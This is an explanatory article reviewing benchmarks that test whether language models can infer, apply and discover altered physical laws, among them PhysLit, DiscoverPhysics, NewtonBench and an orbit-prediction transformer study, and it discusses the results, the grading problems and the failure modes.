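Each run has four stages. The model first reads 10 or 12 short observations, in the words of an eyewitness with no scientific training, and proposes the smallest set of rules that explains them all. It then states how to apply each rule, where the rule holds and what happens in borderline cases. Third, it predicts the outcomes of five new situations. Finally, it reviews its earlier replies and reports any mistakes.

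Every stage runs in a fresh session. When making predictions, the model receives only its own usable rules, not the observations, so it cannot recover a rule it dropped earlier.

Zhang also banned the vocabulary of textbook mechanics from the first stage, so that a model could not paste it in. In the first world, the ban covers velocity, acceleration, inertia, momentum, mass, gravity, friction, energy and physicists' names. The model has to write about pushes, pace and heaviness instead.

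Two LLMs, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, mark each reply against criteria that Zhang fixed in advance. If they disagree on more than a quarter of the verdicts for a world, a human reviewer settles the disputed ones. To pass, a run needs sound rules, a sound restatement of them and five correct predictions. In the first two worlds, the list of rules must also be well organised, without repetition and with links between related rules. Zhang has published the prompts, replies and verdicts on GitHub in *PhysLit* (dongzhang84, 2026).

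### A push that sets the speed

Under Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, or *F* = *ma*. In the first invented world, force equals mass times speed, or *F* = *mv*.

In the real world, a steady 10-newton push accelerates a 2-kilogram block on a smooth, level track at 5 metres per second squared. Starting from rest, the block covers 250 metres (½ × 5 × 10²) in 10 seconds and 1,000 metres in 20, four times as far. In the invented world, the same push might instead move the block at a steady 5 metres per second from the first instant, so it covers 50 metres in 10 seconds and 100 metres in 20, only twice as far. When the push ends, the real block keeps sliding at the speed it has reached, while the invented block stops immediately.

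Objects in the invented world also fall differently, at a constant speed. Weight is proportional to mass, so the mass cancels when one divides weight by mass to find the motion. The result is an acceleration in the real world and a speed in the invented one, and in both worlds it is the same for a boulder and a pebble. A stone in the invented world therefore takes twice as long to fall from a tower twice as tall. A real stone takes only about 1.4 times as long, because it is already moving fast when it reaches the lower half.

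A ball thrown forwards off a cliff shows the difference. A real ball that leaves the hand at 5 metres per second, 20 metres up, falls for about two seconds and lands about 10 metres out. In the invented world, the ball stops moving forwards when it leaves the hand, because the push has ended, and it drops straight down to the foot of the cliff.

The models' rules had to meet six conditions: speed depends on the current force, a greater force gives a greater speed, a heavier object moves more slowly under the same force, motion starts and stops with the force, everything falls at the same constant speed, and forces in the same direction add while opposite ones subtract. A model also failed if it attributed the constant speed to hidden resistance, like that of honey on a moving spoon. A block floating in open space, touching nothing, behaves the same way, which rules out that explanation.

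### Aristotle's world and a world that fades

The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics. Heavy things fall faster than light ones, thick substances slow whatever moves through them, smoke and flame rise on their own, and a cart stops soon after people stop pushing it. These ideas appear many times in models' training data, nearly always described as wrong, and Zhang wanted to know whether a model could reason with them anyway.

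This world is less alien than it looks, because all 12 observations are true on Earth. An iron ball dropped from a tower does beat a dried pea to the ground. Rovelli (2013), in *Aristotle's Physics*, argues that Aristotle gave a correct approximation for objects moving through air or water. A body falling through a fluid settles to a steady speed once the fluid's resistance balances its weight, and that speed is

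*v* = *c* × √(*W* / *ρ*)

where *W* is the body's weight, *ρ* the density of the fluid and *c* a number that depends on the body's shape and size. So heavier bodies do fall faster, and everything falls faster in a thinner fluid. By Rovelli's account, Aristotle lacked only the square root.

A model that explained the observations by Newton's laws would therefore be right about them, and only some of the predictions distinguish between the two theories. One of these concerns two stones of the same shape and size, one twice as heavy as the other, sinking in a pond. In Zhang's answer key, the heavier stone reaches the bottom in half the time the lighter one takes. Rovelli's formula gives about 70 per cent of the lighter stone's time, or somewhat less after allowing for buoyancy.

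In the third, which Zhang calls Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system loses 1 per cent of its value each second, with no friction or other cause. Three of the ten observations contain numbers. The swing of a weight on a spring shrinks from 10 centimetres to 3.7 in 100 seconds. Perfectly insulated water cools from 353 to 319 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 10 seconds. A top slows from 100 to 60.5 radians per second in 50 seconds. Each pair of numbers gives a factor of 0.99 per second, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.37, 0.99¹⁰ is 0.90 and 0.99⁵⁰ is 0.605. The model has to infer that the same rate applies to springs, heat, tops and orbits.

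### Where the runs failed

Each model attempted each world five times, which makes 15 runs per world.

| World | Found the rules | Put them in usable form | Made all the right predictions | Organised the rules well | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = *mv* | 11 | 10 | 14 | 11 | 6 |
| Aristotle's | 10 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Decay World | 7 | 4 | 1 | not marked | 0 |

In the *F* = *mv* world, Claude Opus 4.7 passed three runs, GPT-5.5 passed two, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed one. In Aristotle's world, Claude Opus 4.7 passed two runs, GPT-5.5 passed four, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed none.

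The models passed only 6 of the 15 runs for *F* = *mv*, but they made all the right predictions in 14 runs and got all 45 predictions involving a numerical ratio right. GPT-5.5 met every physics condition in all five of its runs and failed three only because its list of rules was repetitive or had no links between rules. Claude found the right rules every time but twice dropped or distorted one when restating them.

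Gemini failed the first stage in four runs, and Zhang concludes that it had reintroduced *F* = *ma*. But the predictions were all correct in three of those runs, and a model working only from rules that contained *F* = *ma* should have wrongly predicted that the block goes four times as far in twice the time. More likely, Gemini's rules mostly described the invented world but missed one of the six conditions or contained a forbidden word or claim.

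In Aristotle's world, Gemini again failed the first stage four times, and this time some of its errors carried over into its predictions. In two runs, it predicted that an arrow would drop straight down on leaving the bow, even though one of the observations it had started from describes an arrow flying on for many paces. It made this mistake because its rules included nothing to keep the arrow moving.

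Other answers in this world were marked wrong for doubtful reasons. In one run, Claude predicted that a feather in a chamber with no air would fall straight down. This was marked wrong because Aristotle held that a vacuum cannot exist, so the answer key requires the model to reject the situation. But none of the 12 observations mentions airless space. They do include a feather that drifts on the breeze and a pebble that falls more slowly through honey than through air, so a model could sensibly infer that a feather with no air around it would fall straight. A feather in a real vacuum also falls straight down, so the reply doesn't show whether Claude reasoned from the observations or remembered real physics. A model with only a fixed list of observations can't check its inference, whereas Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) let models experiment in simulated worlds.

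Eight of the 15 runs in Decay World failed at the first stage. In four of these, the model described the fading of each system separately and never said that one rate applied to all. In one it gave no rate, in another it assumed a hidden quantity behind the measured ones, and in two it left out something else that the conditions required. In 14 runs the model made at least one wrong prediction.

### Right direction, wrong amount

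The models made 60 numerical predictions in Decay World, four in each run. They got the direction of the change right in all 60 and the amount right in 37. Zhang describes the 23 wrong amounts as leaks from standard physics, most often because the model assumed that some unnamed energy was what fades and worked out everything else from it.

Suppose a flywheel is spinning at 200 radians per second. After 100 seconds in Decay World, its rate is 200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 73. A model might instead apply the 1 per cent loss to the wheel's energy, which in real physics is proportional to the square of its rate of spin. The spin would then lose only about half a per cent a second, and after 100 seconds the wheel would be turning at 200 × 0.99⁵⁰, or 121 radians per second. The model would correctly predict that the wheel slows down but badly underestimate by how much. Its reasoning would also contradict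 the observations, since the top would have slowed only to 78 radians per second in 50 seconds instead of 60.5.

Stanford HAI describes a similar contrast in models that interpret images and video. They can accurately describe a coconut falling from a palm tree but can't estimate its speed. However, those models have to judge distances from pictures, while Zhang's were given all the numbers in text.

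Getting the directions right is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that assumed everything in Decay World decreases would score 60 out of 60. Nine of the ten observations describe something shrinking, slowing or cooling, or falling short of what ordinary physics would give, and the answer to all four numerical questions is a decrease. The failure on amounts is also less complete than it looks from the score of 0 out of 15. A model that gets 62 per cent of single predictions right, with random errors, gets four in a row right only about 15 per cent of the time.

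The answer key can also be disputed. Instead of the energy explanation, dongzhang84's later *PhysLit* page attributes the mistakes to models working out an orbit's radius from the marble's sideways speed. In ordinary gravity, the radius of a circular orbit is proportional to the square of the product of the radius and the speed. If the marble's sideways motion fades by 1 per cent a second, the radius shrinks by about 2 per cent a second, and a 1-metre orbit shrinks to 0.30 metres after a minute. The answer key gives 0.55 metres because it applies the 1 per cent directly to the radius.

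Yet two of the observations describe moving objects that lose speed on their own, and Zhang intended gravity to work as usual apart from the fading, so a careful physicist could well answer 0.30. The rule also can't hold for every measurable quantity. If a pendulum's angle loses 1 per cent a second, the height the bob reaches, which can be measured too, loses about 2 per cent. So a model that derives one quantity from another may break Zhang's rule without reasoning badly, and the 23 wrong amounts are an upper limit on the number of reasoning errors.

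### Banned words, LLM judges and small numbers

A reply that contained a banned word failed even if the model used the word only to deny that it applied. "There is no acceleration in this world" would have failed the run, although it is true of the *F* = *mv* world. The instructions warned the models about this and suggested writing that the pace does not increase. A model that still used a banned word had disobeyed a clear request, but following a rule about wording is a different skill from reasoning about motion.

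The ban did the most harm in Aristotle's world, where the models had to explain why a stone sinks and a piece of dry oak floats. Weight alone can't explain this, since a heavy log floats and a pebble doesn't. The obvious explanation is weight for the same volume, but when Claude wrote "heavier per equal volume", Zhang counted it as a restatement of the forbidden concept of density. Zhang also objected that Claude brought in acceleration by writing that a body "speeds up, slows down, or holds steady", although the observations include a cart that slows to a stop. According to dongzhang84, words such as "dense" and "forceful" counted against the models in an earlier round.

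The judges were unreliable too. In the first round for each world they disagreed on between 27 and 40 per cent of the verdicts, which was enough to trigger human review every time. When they disagreed about the physics, the reviewer sided with the OpenAI judge in 14 cases out of 17 for Aristotle's world, and with the Claude judge in 10 out of 12 for *F* = *mv* and 12 out of 18 for Decay World. In Decay World the OpenAI judge gave faulty grounds in 16 of the 18 disputed cases, citing banned words that the reply didn't contain or objecting to words that weren't on the banned list.

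Zhang deserves credit for finding and publishing this, and the human review corrected many errors. But the reviewer looked only at cases where the judges disagreed, so any mistake they shared went uncorrected. Both judges also belong to the same families as two of the tested models, and the project's only author designed the worlds and wrote the criteria.

The test is small. If the 15 runs are treated as one sample, six passes are compatible with a true pass rate of about 20 to 64 per cent, and no passes with a rate of up to about 20 per cent. These ranges understate the uncertainty, because all the runs in a world use the same observations and the same five questions. The instructions also made a large difference. When Zhang added a paragraph asking for the smallest set of rules, with derived rules marked as such, the number of passes in the *F* = *mv* world rose from one to six, dongzhang84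 reports. Zhang describes the results as patterns in these runs, not estimates of how models behave in general, and doesn't rank the three models.

### Reviewing their own work

In the last stage, the model receives its three earlier replies and answers five questions about them. It has to say, for example, whether it used ideas that the observations didn't supply, whether all its predictions follow from its rules, and how much ordinary physics influenced it.

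| World | Runs with an error in the first three stages | Runs in which the model reported no error |
|---|---|---|
| *F* = *mv* | 6 | 5 |
| Aristotle's | 9 | 7 |
| Decay World | 15 | 10 |

The models missed the error in 22 of 30 runs. In Decay World, they most often endorsed rules that had failed. Two chatbots made the opposite mistake when they withdrew a correct beam formula after an engineer asked for an explanation. This suggests that a person's doubt may be more likely than an actual error to make a model change its answer.

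The set-up is partly to blame. The model reviews its replies without seeing the observations, so it can check its predictions against its rules but can't easily tell whether the rules left something out. It doesn't know the marking criteria either, so it has no reason to report "dense" as an error. The count also includes only runs that contained an error. Without knowing how often the models reported errors in sound runs, we can't tell whether they were bad at telling good work from bad or just reluctant to report faults. Errors like the flywheel one are the fairest test, because the text under review contains both the rule and the number that breaks it, but Zhang's totals don't separate them from the rest.

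### Habit or missing understanding

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) offers one reason why altered premises are hard for language models. To answer a counterfactual question, a model must first read the premise as a change to the world and then work out what follows. Training data describe the world as it is, so models get little direct practice in either step.

On that view, slipping back to real physics is a strong habit in a system that may well understand the physics. Zhang's results partly support this. The models kept to a single strange law almost perfectly when they made predictions in the *F* = *mv* world, which would be difficult for a system that could only repeat familiar sentences. Repetition doesn't explain the typical slip in Decay World well either. To get 121 for the flywheel, a model must know that energy is proportional to the square of the spin rate and apply this correctly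 to a case it hasn't seen.

But knowing a relation includes knowing when it applies. The chatbots that applied the formula for a load at the tip of a beam to a load at its middle had also recalled the formula correctly. A model with an integrated understanding should notice that 121 breaks the rule it wrote down one stage earlier, and these models mostly didn't, either when predicting or when reviewing. Asking the model to check each number against its rule before answering could separate the two explanations. If habit causes the slips, the check should remove most of them. Zhang's added paragraph was about how to organise the rules, so it doesn't settle the question.

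Zhang also did not give the test to people, who might do well in the *F* = *mv* world because some common mistakes about real motion are correct there. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (Vicovaro, 2023) reviews experiments in which people predicted the path of a ball released by a moving carrier. About half expected it to fall straight down, as it does in the invented world. When people tried to drop a ball on a target while walking, about half let go directly above the target and missed. Many people also think of a push as something that a moving object carries with it and gradually uses up. Zhang's criteria accept this as one explanation of the arrow in Aristotle's world.

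Untrained people would therefore have less to unlearn in the first two worlds than a model trained on physics textbooks. They would probably do worse in Decay World, where the answers require compounding a loss over 30 to 100 seconds. Physicists would be a better comparison, since they too would have to set aside what they had learned.

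## Finding unknown physical laws by experiment

In PhysLit, Zhang chose the observations and the models had to explain them. A physicist who meets an unfamiliar effect must also decide what to measure, and a poor choice can hide the law. Several recent tests have language models make this decision by running experiments in simulated worlds. In May 2026 Wiemann and colleagues released one called DiscoverPhysics, which tests whether a model can predict what happens in such a world and whether it can explain why.

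### Experiments on a flat surface

DiscoverPhysics has 22 worlds. The researchers published 11 and kept the rest private to keep them out of models' training data. In the published worlds, particles move on a flat surface under a hidden law. In one, gravity fades unusually fast with distance. In others, invisible particles pull on the visible ones, or space pushes everything in one direction.

The language model works as an agent, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. In each of up to 16 rounds, it can place test particles, choose their starting positions, velocities and charges, and set when to measure them. A charge here is any property that sets how strongly a particle causes or responds to a force, so mass is the charge of gravity. The simulator returns the measurements as raw numbers with some random noise. The model can also write a candidate law as a short program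 and use a fitting routine to adjust its constants to the data so far. The model is told that the laws may differ from ours, but not how.

When the model stops, it submits a few sentences explaining the world's physics and a program that predicts where particles will go.

### A force that reverses

In the world called "oscillator", a particle fixed at the centre acts on a movable probe. The force weakens in proportion to distance, as ordinary gravity would on a flat surface, but it also switches back and forth between attraction and repulsion. The probe's acceleration towards the centre is

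*a* = 0.8 × (*p*₁ / *p*₂) × cos(π*t*/2) / *r*

where *p*₁ is the strength of the central particle, *p*₂ the inertia of the probe, *r* the distance between them and *t* the time. A full cycle takes four time units. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both 1, a probe released at rest two units from the centre drifts inwards by about a third of a unit, turns round, and is nearly back where it started after four time units. Under a steady attraction of the same initial strength, it would reach the centre in less than three.

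Claude Opus 4.7 solved this world in one run and failed in another with the same instructions. In the successful run, it first took measurements across a wide range of positions and times and found that the probes' velocities rose and fell. In the second round, it measured over much longer times to find the frequency. In the third, it concluded that the force depended on time and requested a fit to check this. The fit supported this conclusion, and the model submitted the law after the fourth round.

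The failed run also began with a broad sweep, but Opus 4.7 guessed a steady force proportional to 1/*r* from how the particles moved at short times. It then measured only at very short times. In the third round it requested a fit and got an error, and in the fourth it chose even shorter times. It submitted the steady law after the fifth round, with 11 rounds unused.

The guess correctly described how the force depends on distance but not how it changes over time, and short measurements could not reveal the mistake. After 0.2 time units, the probe in the example has moved 0.0080 units under a steady force and 0.0079 under the real one. Both runs used the same model, so the difference between them came from when it chose to measure, not how much physics it knew.

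### Two scores for one law

The first score is the trajectory error. The simulator releases particles the model has never seen, and the model's program predicts their paths. The error is the mean squared distance between the predicted and true positions, divided by the variance of the true positions. A program that put every particle at the average position would score about 1, and a score below 0.1 passes. Before scoring, the researchers refit the program's constants to the data the model collected, so the score depends mainly on the form of the law.

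For the second score, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 grades the explanation against a marking scheme that experts wrote for each world. In the world with screened gravity, for example, the force dies away exponentially beyond a distance of about two units, the screening length. An explanation earns 10 points if it describes this fading, puts the screening length between roughly 1 and 4, and identifies which property makes a particle attract others and which makes it resist acceleration. It earns 4 to 6 if it describes a steady attraction but misses the screening. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the force is inversely proportional to distance to the power 1.5, and got 3. Between two and ten units from the source, the force in its law falls by a factor of 11, while the true force falls by a factor of about 150.

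A model passes a world if its trajectory error is below 0.1 and its explanation scores at least 9 out of 10 in the same run. Each of the 11 models attempted every world five times. The table shows the six best models, with explanation scores rescaled to 0–1.

| Model | Worlds passed in a single attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five | Mean explanation score | Typical trajectory error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
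| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 9.1% | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.0% | 4.5% | 0.24 | 1.0 |

Opus 4.7 passed half the worlds, but only with five tries at each. To see whether the choice of experiments mattered, the researchers also ran sessions in which the simulator placed the particles at random. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose their own experiments. The open-source models did about equally well either way, so they apparently gained little from choosing.

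### Prediction without explanation, and the reverse

GPT-5.5 had the lowest trajectory error and Opus 4.7 the highest explanation score. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and refine its constants instead of revising its picture of the world. The averages alone can't support that interpretation, because 0.61 and 0.59 each have a standard error of 0.03.

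Other results support it better. In the published worlds, GPT-5.5 met the prediction standard in 35 of 55 runs and Opus 4.7 in 25. Yet over all 22 worlds, Opus 4.7 met both standards together more often. When the researchers varied the number of rounds, GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after about four rounds, while its predictions kept improving. Opus 4.7's explanations started worse and were still improving at 16 rounds.

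A flexible formula can predict the motion of particles closely without being the law that governs it, so accurate prediction doesn't prove understanding. The same concern applies to networks trained only on orbits. But a bad prediction doesn't prove a lack of understanding either. In a world with an inverse-square attraction, four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the correct force and still failed. One of the test particles heads straight through the centre, where the force in the formula becomes infinite, and GPT-5.5's programs handled this badly, with one sending the particle 252 units away. Opus 4.7 sometimes described the physics correctly but wrote a program that didn't match its description.

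The explanation score has faults too. In one world, Qwen3.5-397B reported an inverse-square force with a strength of about 0.16, and its program's mean squared error was only 0.0005. The judge gave the explanation 5 out of 10 because it missed the "fractional Laplacian", the unusual field equation from which the researchers had built the world. But on a flat surface, that equation with an exponent of one half produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a strength of 1/2π, or about 0.159. If the world used that exponent, as seems likely from the matching strengths, the model had described everything that an experiment could reveal. The judge also wrongly called an inverse-square force the standard result on a flat surface, where the force normally falls as 1/*r*.

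Some of the gap between the scores may therefore come from bad code or from a marker looking for a particular term. The gap is still a good reason not to judge a model by its predictions alone. As the screened force shows, a wrong formula can come close to the right one over the distances the model happens to test.

### Particles that the models could not see

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed every time in four of the published worlds, in each case partly because they didn't consider the right kind of law. One of these worlds contains 20 visible particles and 10 hidden ones, all of which attract the probes. Neither model proposed hidden sources in any run. GPT-5.5 instead proposed a spring-like force pulling everything towards the centre, and Opus 4.7 proposed a stronger pull from the visible particles. In one run, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could cause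 and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion.

Astronomers inferred dark matter from a similar discrepancy in the motion of galaxies. Both models surely encountered this many times in training and could explain it on request, but neither applied the idea to its own data, where it was needed.

In another world, the particles are all visible but belong to three kinds. One kind pulls three times as strongly as another, and the third repels. In all ten runs, the proposed law gave every particle the same strength. Releasing a probe close to an isolated particle would have measured its strength directly, but no run included this test. In two runs, Opus 4.7 worked out different strengths for individual particles, then discarded the result as overfitting, the mistake of treating noise as a pattern.

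In the published worlds, 50 runs missed the prediction standard. Wiemann and colleagues had Opus 4.7 read the records of those runs and assign each one a main cause of failure.

| Main cause of failure | Opus 4.7 (30 runs) | GPT-5.5 (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Experiments could not separate rival laws | 8 | 1 |
| Program broke down when particles came close together | 2 | 8 |
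| Program did not match the model's own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Took a real effect for noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored signs of a poor fit | 2 | 2 |
| Stopped too early or too late | 3 | 0 |

Opus 4.7 judged its own failures, and many failures probably had more than one cause. The counts still suggest that the models fail differently. GPT-5.5 mostly lacked the right idea or a robust program, while Opus 4.7 more often had an adequate idea but tested it badly.

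### Textbook formulas with altered exponents

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) sets a problem that is easier in one respect, because the model is told from the start which quantities matter. It alters 12 textbook laws, including those for gravity, refraction and radioactive decay, in steps to make 108 new ones. For example, the gravitational force, which is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² in Newton's law, becomes proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*^1.5, then (*m*₁*m*₂)²/*r*^1.5, then (*m*₁ + *m*₂)²/*r*^1.5.

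The model picks the masses and the distance and gets back the force, in up to 10 rounds of 20 measurements each. If it sets both masses to 1 and doubles the distance, the force falls by a factor of 2.8 instead of 4, which shows the new exponent but not how the force depends on the masses. Doubling one mass then multiplies the force by 2 under the first altered law, 4 under the second and 2.25 under the third.

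In this simplest setting, the model directly measures the quantity that the law determines. In the other two, the law is one part of a larger experiment. To find an altered formula for the speed of sound, for example, the model chooses a gas and the distance to a wall, but receives only the time an echo takes to return. Testing each of the 108 laws in all three settings gives 324 tasks. An answer is correct if the formula has the right form, even if its constants are wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the 11 models, averaged over four runs.

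| Model | Measured directly, least altered laws | Measured directly, most altered laws | Complex experiment, least altered laws | Complex experiment, most altered laws | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 72.9 | 40.3 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 69.4 | 62.5 | 16.7 | 65.4 |
| o4-mini | 88.9 | 52.8 | 47.2 | 2.8 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 5.8 |

GPT-5 had little trouble departing from the familiar formula. When it could measure the law directly, its score was almost the same for the most altered laws as for the least altered. Its score fell far more when it had to separate the law from the rest of an experiment. The other models did much worse on heavily altered laws, but these laws are also more complicated, so the lower scores don't show that the models were relying on the textbook version.

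When Zheng and colleagues gave the models a tool for running code, GPT-4.1's score rose from 5.8 to 18.9 per cent, probably because it no longer had to do the arithmetic itself, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50.6 to 40.9 per cent. They suggest that stronger models used the code to fit formulas and settled too soon on one that was good enough. Part of their evidence, which they describe as only suggestive, is that Gemini 2.5 Flash used words such as "alternatively" less often in its reasoning.

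Adding random errors at a level of just 0.0001 to the measurements also cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12 to 16 per cent. As the researchers increased this noise further, the model found the right formula less and less often, but the formulas it proposed predicted the numbers about as well as before, so here too a formula with the wrong form could give nearly correct predictions.

Newer models are better at problems of this type. *Unsatz* (2026), a test from November, has 80 simulated worlds and doesn't tell the agent the form of the equation. GPT-6-Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while none of the other seven agents solved more than 24. Heavier budget use did not explain the difference, since DeepSeek and Kimi used 90 per cent of their budgets, nearly as much as GPT-6-Astra, and solved about a third as many worlds.

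### A room with one strange law

In all of these tests, the model is told that there is a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes that hint. The model is placed in a simulated glass room containing coloured balls and a box, and is told only to explore freely and report what it learns. It has up to 100 turns, in which it can push, throw, hold and release objects, and design tools such as a pendulum or a weighing platform.

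One of the 15 scenes follows ordinary physics, and each of the others changes one law. In one, heavier objects fall more slowly, and a ball four times as heavy as another accelerates half as fast. In another, no object can exceed a certain speed. In a third, two balls swap colours whenever they touch.

Another language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, judges whether a report counts as a discovery. The report must state the altered law correctly, including when it applies and to which objects, and the recorded experiments must support everything the report claims. GPT-6-Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs in the altered scenes (16.7 per cent). The 11 other models, including Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.7, made none.

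The ranking depends heavily on the second check, which tests whether the evidence supports a report's claims. Opus 5 stated the law correctly in 16.7 per cent of runs, close to GPT-6-Astra's 19.0 per cent, but none of its reports passed this check, while 97.6 per cent of GPT-6-Astra's did. A report fails if it contains one unsupported claim, so a model that explores longer and claims more has more chances to fail. Opus 5 used 86 turns on average and GPT-6-Astra used 39. The judge comes from OpenAI, which also makes GPT-6-Astra.

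GPT-6-Astra's best runs show careful experimental design. In the colour-swapping scene, a red and a blue ball had changed colour in one collision and changed back in the next. Either the balls were exchanging colours, or each was flipping between red and blue at each collision, whatever the other ball's colour. GPT-6-Astra collided two red balls, which would both turn blue if they were flipping. They stayed red, so the model ruled out flipping.

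In another scene, a force drives the red ball north but pauses for ten seconds whenever the model pushes or throws something. GPT-6-Astra saw the red ball start moving by itself, postponed the collision test it had planned, and timed the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan and never investigated the motion. On average, it ended its explorations after 11 turns.

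GPT-6-Astra's usual failure was an incomplete law. It might establish that two red balls attract each other without finding out how the force depends on distance or whether it acts on other red balls. Nobody had asked it for a complete law, so stopping there was not unreasonable. When Yang and colleagues did ask for one and added a clue about the scene, its discovery rate rose only to 28.6 per cent, so not knowing what to look for explains only some of the failures. Raising the limit to 500 turns made no difference, because the model still stopped after about 40. When it could not build tools, it made 2 discoveries in 42 runs instead of 7. With so few runs, the effects of both the clue and the tools could be due to chance.

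Many models claimed to find strange physics where there was none, so reluctance to abandon ordinary physics does not seem to have been the main obstacle. In the scene where nothing had changed, the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports for claiming a strange law or explaining ordinary motion without enough evidence. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, concluded that a decorative grey tile had low friction because a ball rolled further on it after an equal push. But the ball was already moving before each push, possibly at different speeds.

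## Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

Astronomers can't push planets to see what happens, as the models in the glass room could with a ball, so they had to find the law of gravitation by watching. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out from observations that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and his rules predicted the planets' positions accurately. Later that century, Isaac Newton derived the same ellipses from a force between any two masses, and his law also covers tides, falling apples and spacecraft. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

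Their main experiment trained a small network only on simulated orbits, with no text. They also ran a separate, much smaller test on three chatbots.

### Orbits written as tokens

The network is a transformer, the design behind LLMs, with 109 million parameters. The largest LLMs are about ten thousand times bigger, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a commentary on the work. Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They left out the planets' tiny pull on one another. They recorded the positions every week for half the systems and every six months for the other half.

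They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and gave each bin its own token. The network learned to predict the next token, as LLMs do. Its predictions for solar systems it had not trained on had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

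### What the network assumes

The series 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if the numbers double, or with 14 if the steps grow by two. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when the examples allow several. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics from the orbits would prefer rules built from Newtonian quantities.

For a planet and a star, these are the two masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star, six numbers in all for a flat orbit. The researchers invented 100 small tasks, each with 100 training examples, in which the right answer was a fixed combination of the six numbers. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the network on each task and ran all the copies on the same new orbits.

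If two planets have nearly the same six numbers, the right answers for them are nearly the same in every task. The standard for comparison was an "oracle", a simple program that received the six numbers directly. The network's answers did not follow the oracle's, and were often similar for very different states and different for nearly identical ones.

### Asking for the force

Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its star proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The force on the planet always points toward the star. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each of the Sun's eight planets, training it on the correct force at 1 per cent of the points. They scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1.

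A network that had recovered Newton's law could have calculated the other forces from a single correct value. Mercury's distance from the Sun varies between 0.31 and 0.47 AU, so the force at its farthest point must be 0.43 times the force at its nearest. The network could predict the orbits, but its forces bore little resemblance to this pattern. An oracle that copied the forces from the most similar known states did well.

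Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. This technique searches combinations of simple operations, such as adding, multiplying and taking sines, for a formula that fits the numbers. It recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times. They also ran it on five samples of the network's predictions, which they call galaxies.

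| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. The researchers conclude that the network relies on piecemeal heuristics and behaves as if it had a different law for each galaxy. If so, it lacks the single compact procedure that Beckmann and Queloz require for principled understanding.

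The claim about different laws goes further than the evidence. According to the paper, each galaxy is a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The network is unlikely to have switched laws between such draws. More likely, no short formula fits its predictions well, and the search returned a different poor fit each time. Either way, the network had not learned to apply the inverse-square law.

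The test on the size of the force was also harder for the network than for the oracle. A planet's own mass has no visible effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so the size of the force can't be worked out from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two correct forces from each test system in the training data. But the network did not receive these forces when it made its predictions, so it had to memorise a constant for each of 1,000 systems, while the oracle received the masses.

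The researchers therefore also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Each body visibly moves the other, so the positions reveal both masses. This network did no better on the inductive-bias test. Its implied force was proportional to *m*₁/e^*r*, which at least rises with one mass and falls with distance. The test on the Sun's planets also avoids the problem, because the scaling removes the masses and the direction of the force depends only on position.

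### Why good predictions leave the law open

A planet subject only to its star's gravity repeats the same path. Someone with a long enough record can predict its next position by replaying the last orbit, fitting an ellipse or calculating the force, and all three methods give the same answer. Their predictions differ only in new situations, such as another star passing by, and the training data contained none. The agents that Wiemann and colleagues tested could design an experiment to distinguish between rival laws, but a network trained on recorded orbits cannot.

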